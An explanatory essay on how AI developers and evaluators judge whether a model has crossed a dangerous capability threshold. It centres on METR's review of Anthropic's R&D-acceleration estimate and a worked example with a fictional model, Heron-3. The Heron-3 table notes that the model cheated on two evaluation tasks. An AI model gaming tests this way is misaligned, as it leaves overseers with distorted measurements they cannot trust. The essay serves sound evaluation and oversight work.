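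METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, because people answer such polls with little thought.

The 80% matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one. That figure falls within both the index's interval and METR's range, so the evidence can't show that Anthropic was below its threshold.

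Anthropic's August risk report stated only that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR estimated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If the August report had given the estimate and its interval, readers could have seen how close the company was to the threshold.

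Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Its full report had about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

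His second reason is serious because publishing a method for acceleration could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But accepting it means that a company can be the only source of evidence about its own threshold and can decide which parts the public sees. A newer arrangement limits that power. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees in October received access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

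### Writing up an out-of-range result

Take a fictional model, Heron-3, whose developer has promised stronger security for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. The longest tasks available take people about 16 hours. An evaluator could report the result like this:

| Entry | Report on Heron-3 |
|---|---|
| Bound | The 50% time horizon is at least 16 hours. |
| Items near the bound | 20 software tasks of about 16 hours, each from a different family. No task is longer. |
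| Human times | Measured for 12 tasks, estimated by experts for 8. |
| Result and interval | 16 of 20 solved (80%), with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. The test gives no upper limit on the horizon. |
| Scoring rules tried | The model cheated on 2 tasks. Counted as failures (the rule chosen in advance): 80%. Left out: 89%, interval 65% to 99%. Counted as successes: 90%, interval 68% to 99%. |
| Harness and budget | A harness that keeps the model's reasoning. One attempt per task, with up to 50 million tokens. At half that budget the model solved 75%. |
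| Claim supported | Heron-3 can solve more than half of software tasks like these that take a skilled person 16 hours. |
| Claim not supported | Heron-3's horizon is below 40 hours. |

Under every scoring rule, the whole interval for the success rate on 16-hour tasks is above 50%, so the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time must be longer than 16 hours. This bound doesn't depend on the shape of a fitted curve. It also holds on the 12 tasks with measured human times, of which the model solved 10 (interval 52% to 98%).

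A single best estimate would depend on the slope, at about 79 hours for a slope of 0.6 and 177 hours for 0.4. The success rate was also still rising with the budget. The evaluator therefore reports "at least 16 hours" and doesn't plot a point on a trend line.

To find out whether Heron-3 is below the developer's threshold, the evaluator would need tasks that take no more than 40 hours and that the model mostly fails. With 20 independent 40-hour tasks, the rule could be:

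| Tasks solved | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | The horizon is below 40 hours |
| 6 to 14 | The test doesn't decide |
| 15 to 20 | The horizon is above 40 hours |

In the top and bottom rows, the whole 95% interval for the success rate is on one side of 50%. At a slope of 0.6, even a model with a true horizon of 20 hours, half the threshold, would solve five or fewer of the 20 tasks only about one time in four. More tasks would help, but one human baseline for each of these 20 would already take 800 hours. The developer should therefore decide before the test what it will do if the result falls in the middle row.

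### Whether to treat the threshold as crossed

If a model would very likely pass a test whether or not it has crossed a threshold, a pass hardly changes the probability that it has. Suppose a developer puts that probability at 30% before the test. A model above the threshold would certainly pass, and one below it would pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability is 31%. The developer still has to decide, based almost entirely on other evidence, such as the trend in earlier models.

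If the only choice is between taking precautions now and taking none, precautions have the lower expected cost when

probability of having crossed > F / (F + M)

F is the loss from a false alarm, and M is the loss from missing a real crossing. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 10%. The 31% in the example is well above that. At 31%, the developer should wait only if a missed crossing is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

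Anthropic's recent decisions give some idea of how much time and staff precautions require. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial delay. If a false alarm causes a more careful developer to fall behind and a less careful one to take the lead, it also harms safety.

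Missing a threshold crossing can do permanent damage, because a developer can't take back a stolen model the way it can end a delay. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that the leading developers are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale. If a model needs better protection than that, the longer the developer takes to recognise this, the longer a state has to steal the model.

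Anthropic eventually acted on what it expected. On 2 November, its filing for a stock-market listing said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, an amended filing declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. These statements are compatible because the policy covers anticipated as well as observed acceleration, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains.

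If the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, as METR thinks plausible, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late. At twice the old pace, models would have improved in that time as much as they previously did in nearly eight months. Waiting for a clearer result is therefore riskier when the feared capability is the ability to speed up AI progress, because models improve faster during the wait.

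One argument against treating every saturated test as a crossed threshold is that once the best models pass all the available tests, every new release would count as crossing it. The threshold would then no longer separate dangerous models from merely capable ones. Developers would also have a reason to redefine it. But if saturating a test has no consequences for developers, they have little reason to pay for a harder one.

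Temporary precautions reduce both problems. A developer can apply the safeguards required for a crossed threshold as soon as its tests stop being informative, and state in advance which result would lift them. For Heron-3, that result would be five or fewer successes on the 20 longer tasks. The developer bears the burden of the safeguards until it has better evidence, so it has a reason to get that evidence quickly.

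Anthropic is trying a limited precaution of this kind. For the first 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, staff may use the model for safety research but not for research towards more capable models, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. Two weeks is enough time to run existing tests and read many transcripts, but not to write and time a set of 40-hour tasks, so those would have to be ready before training ends.
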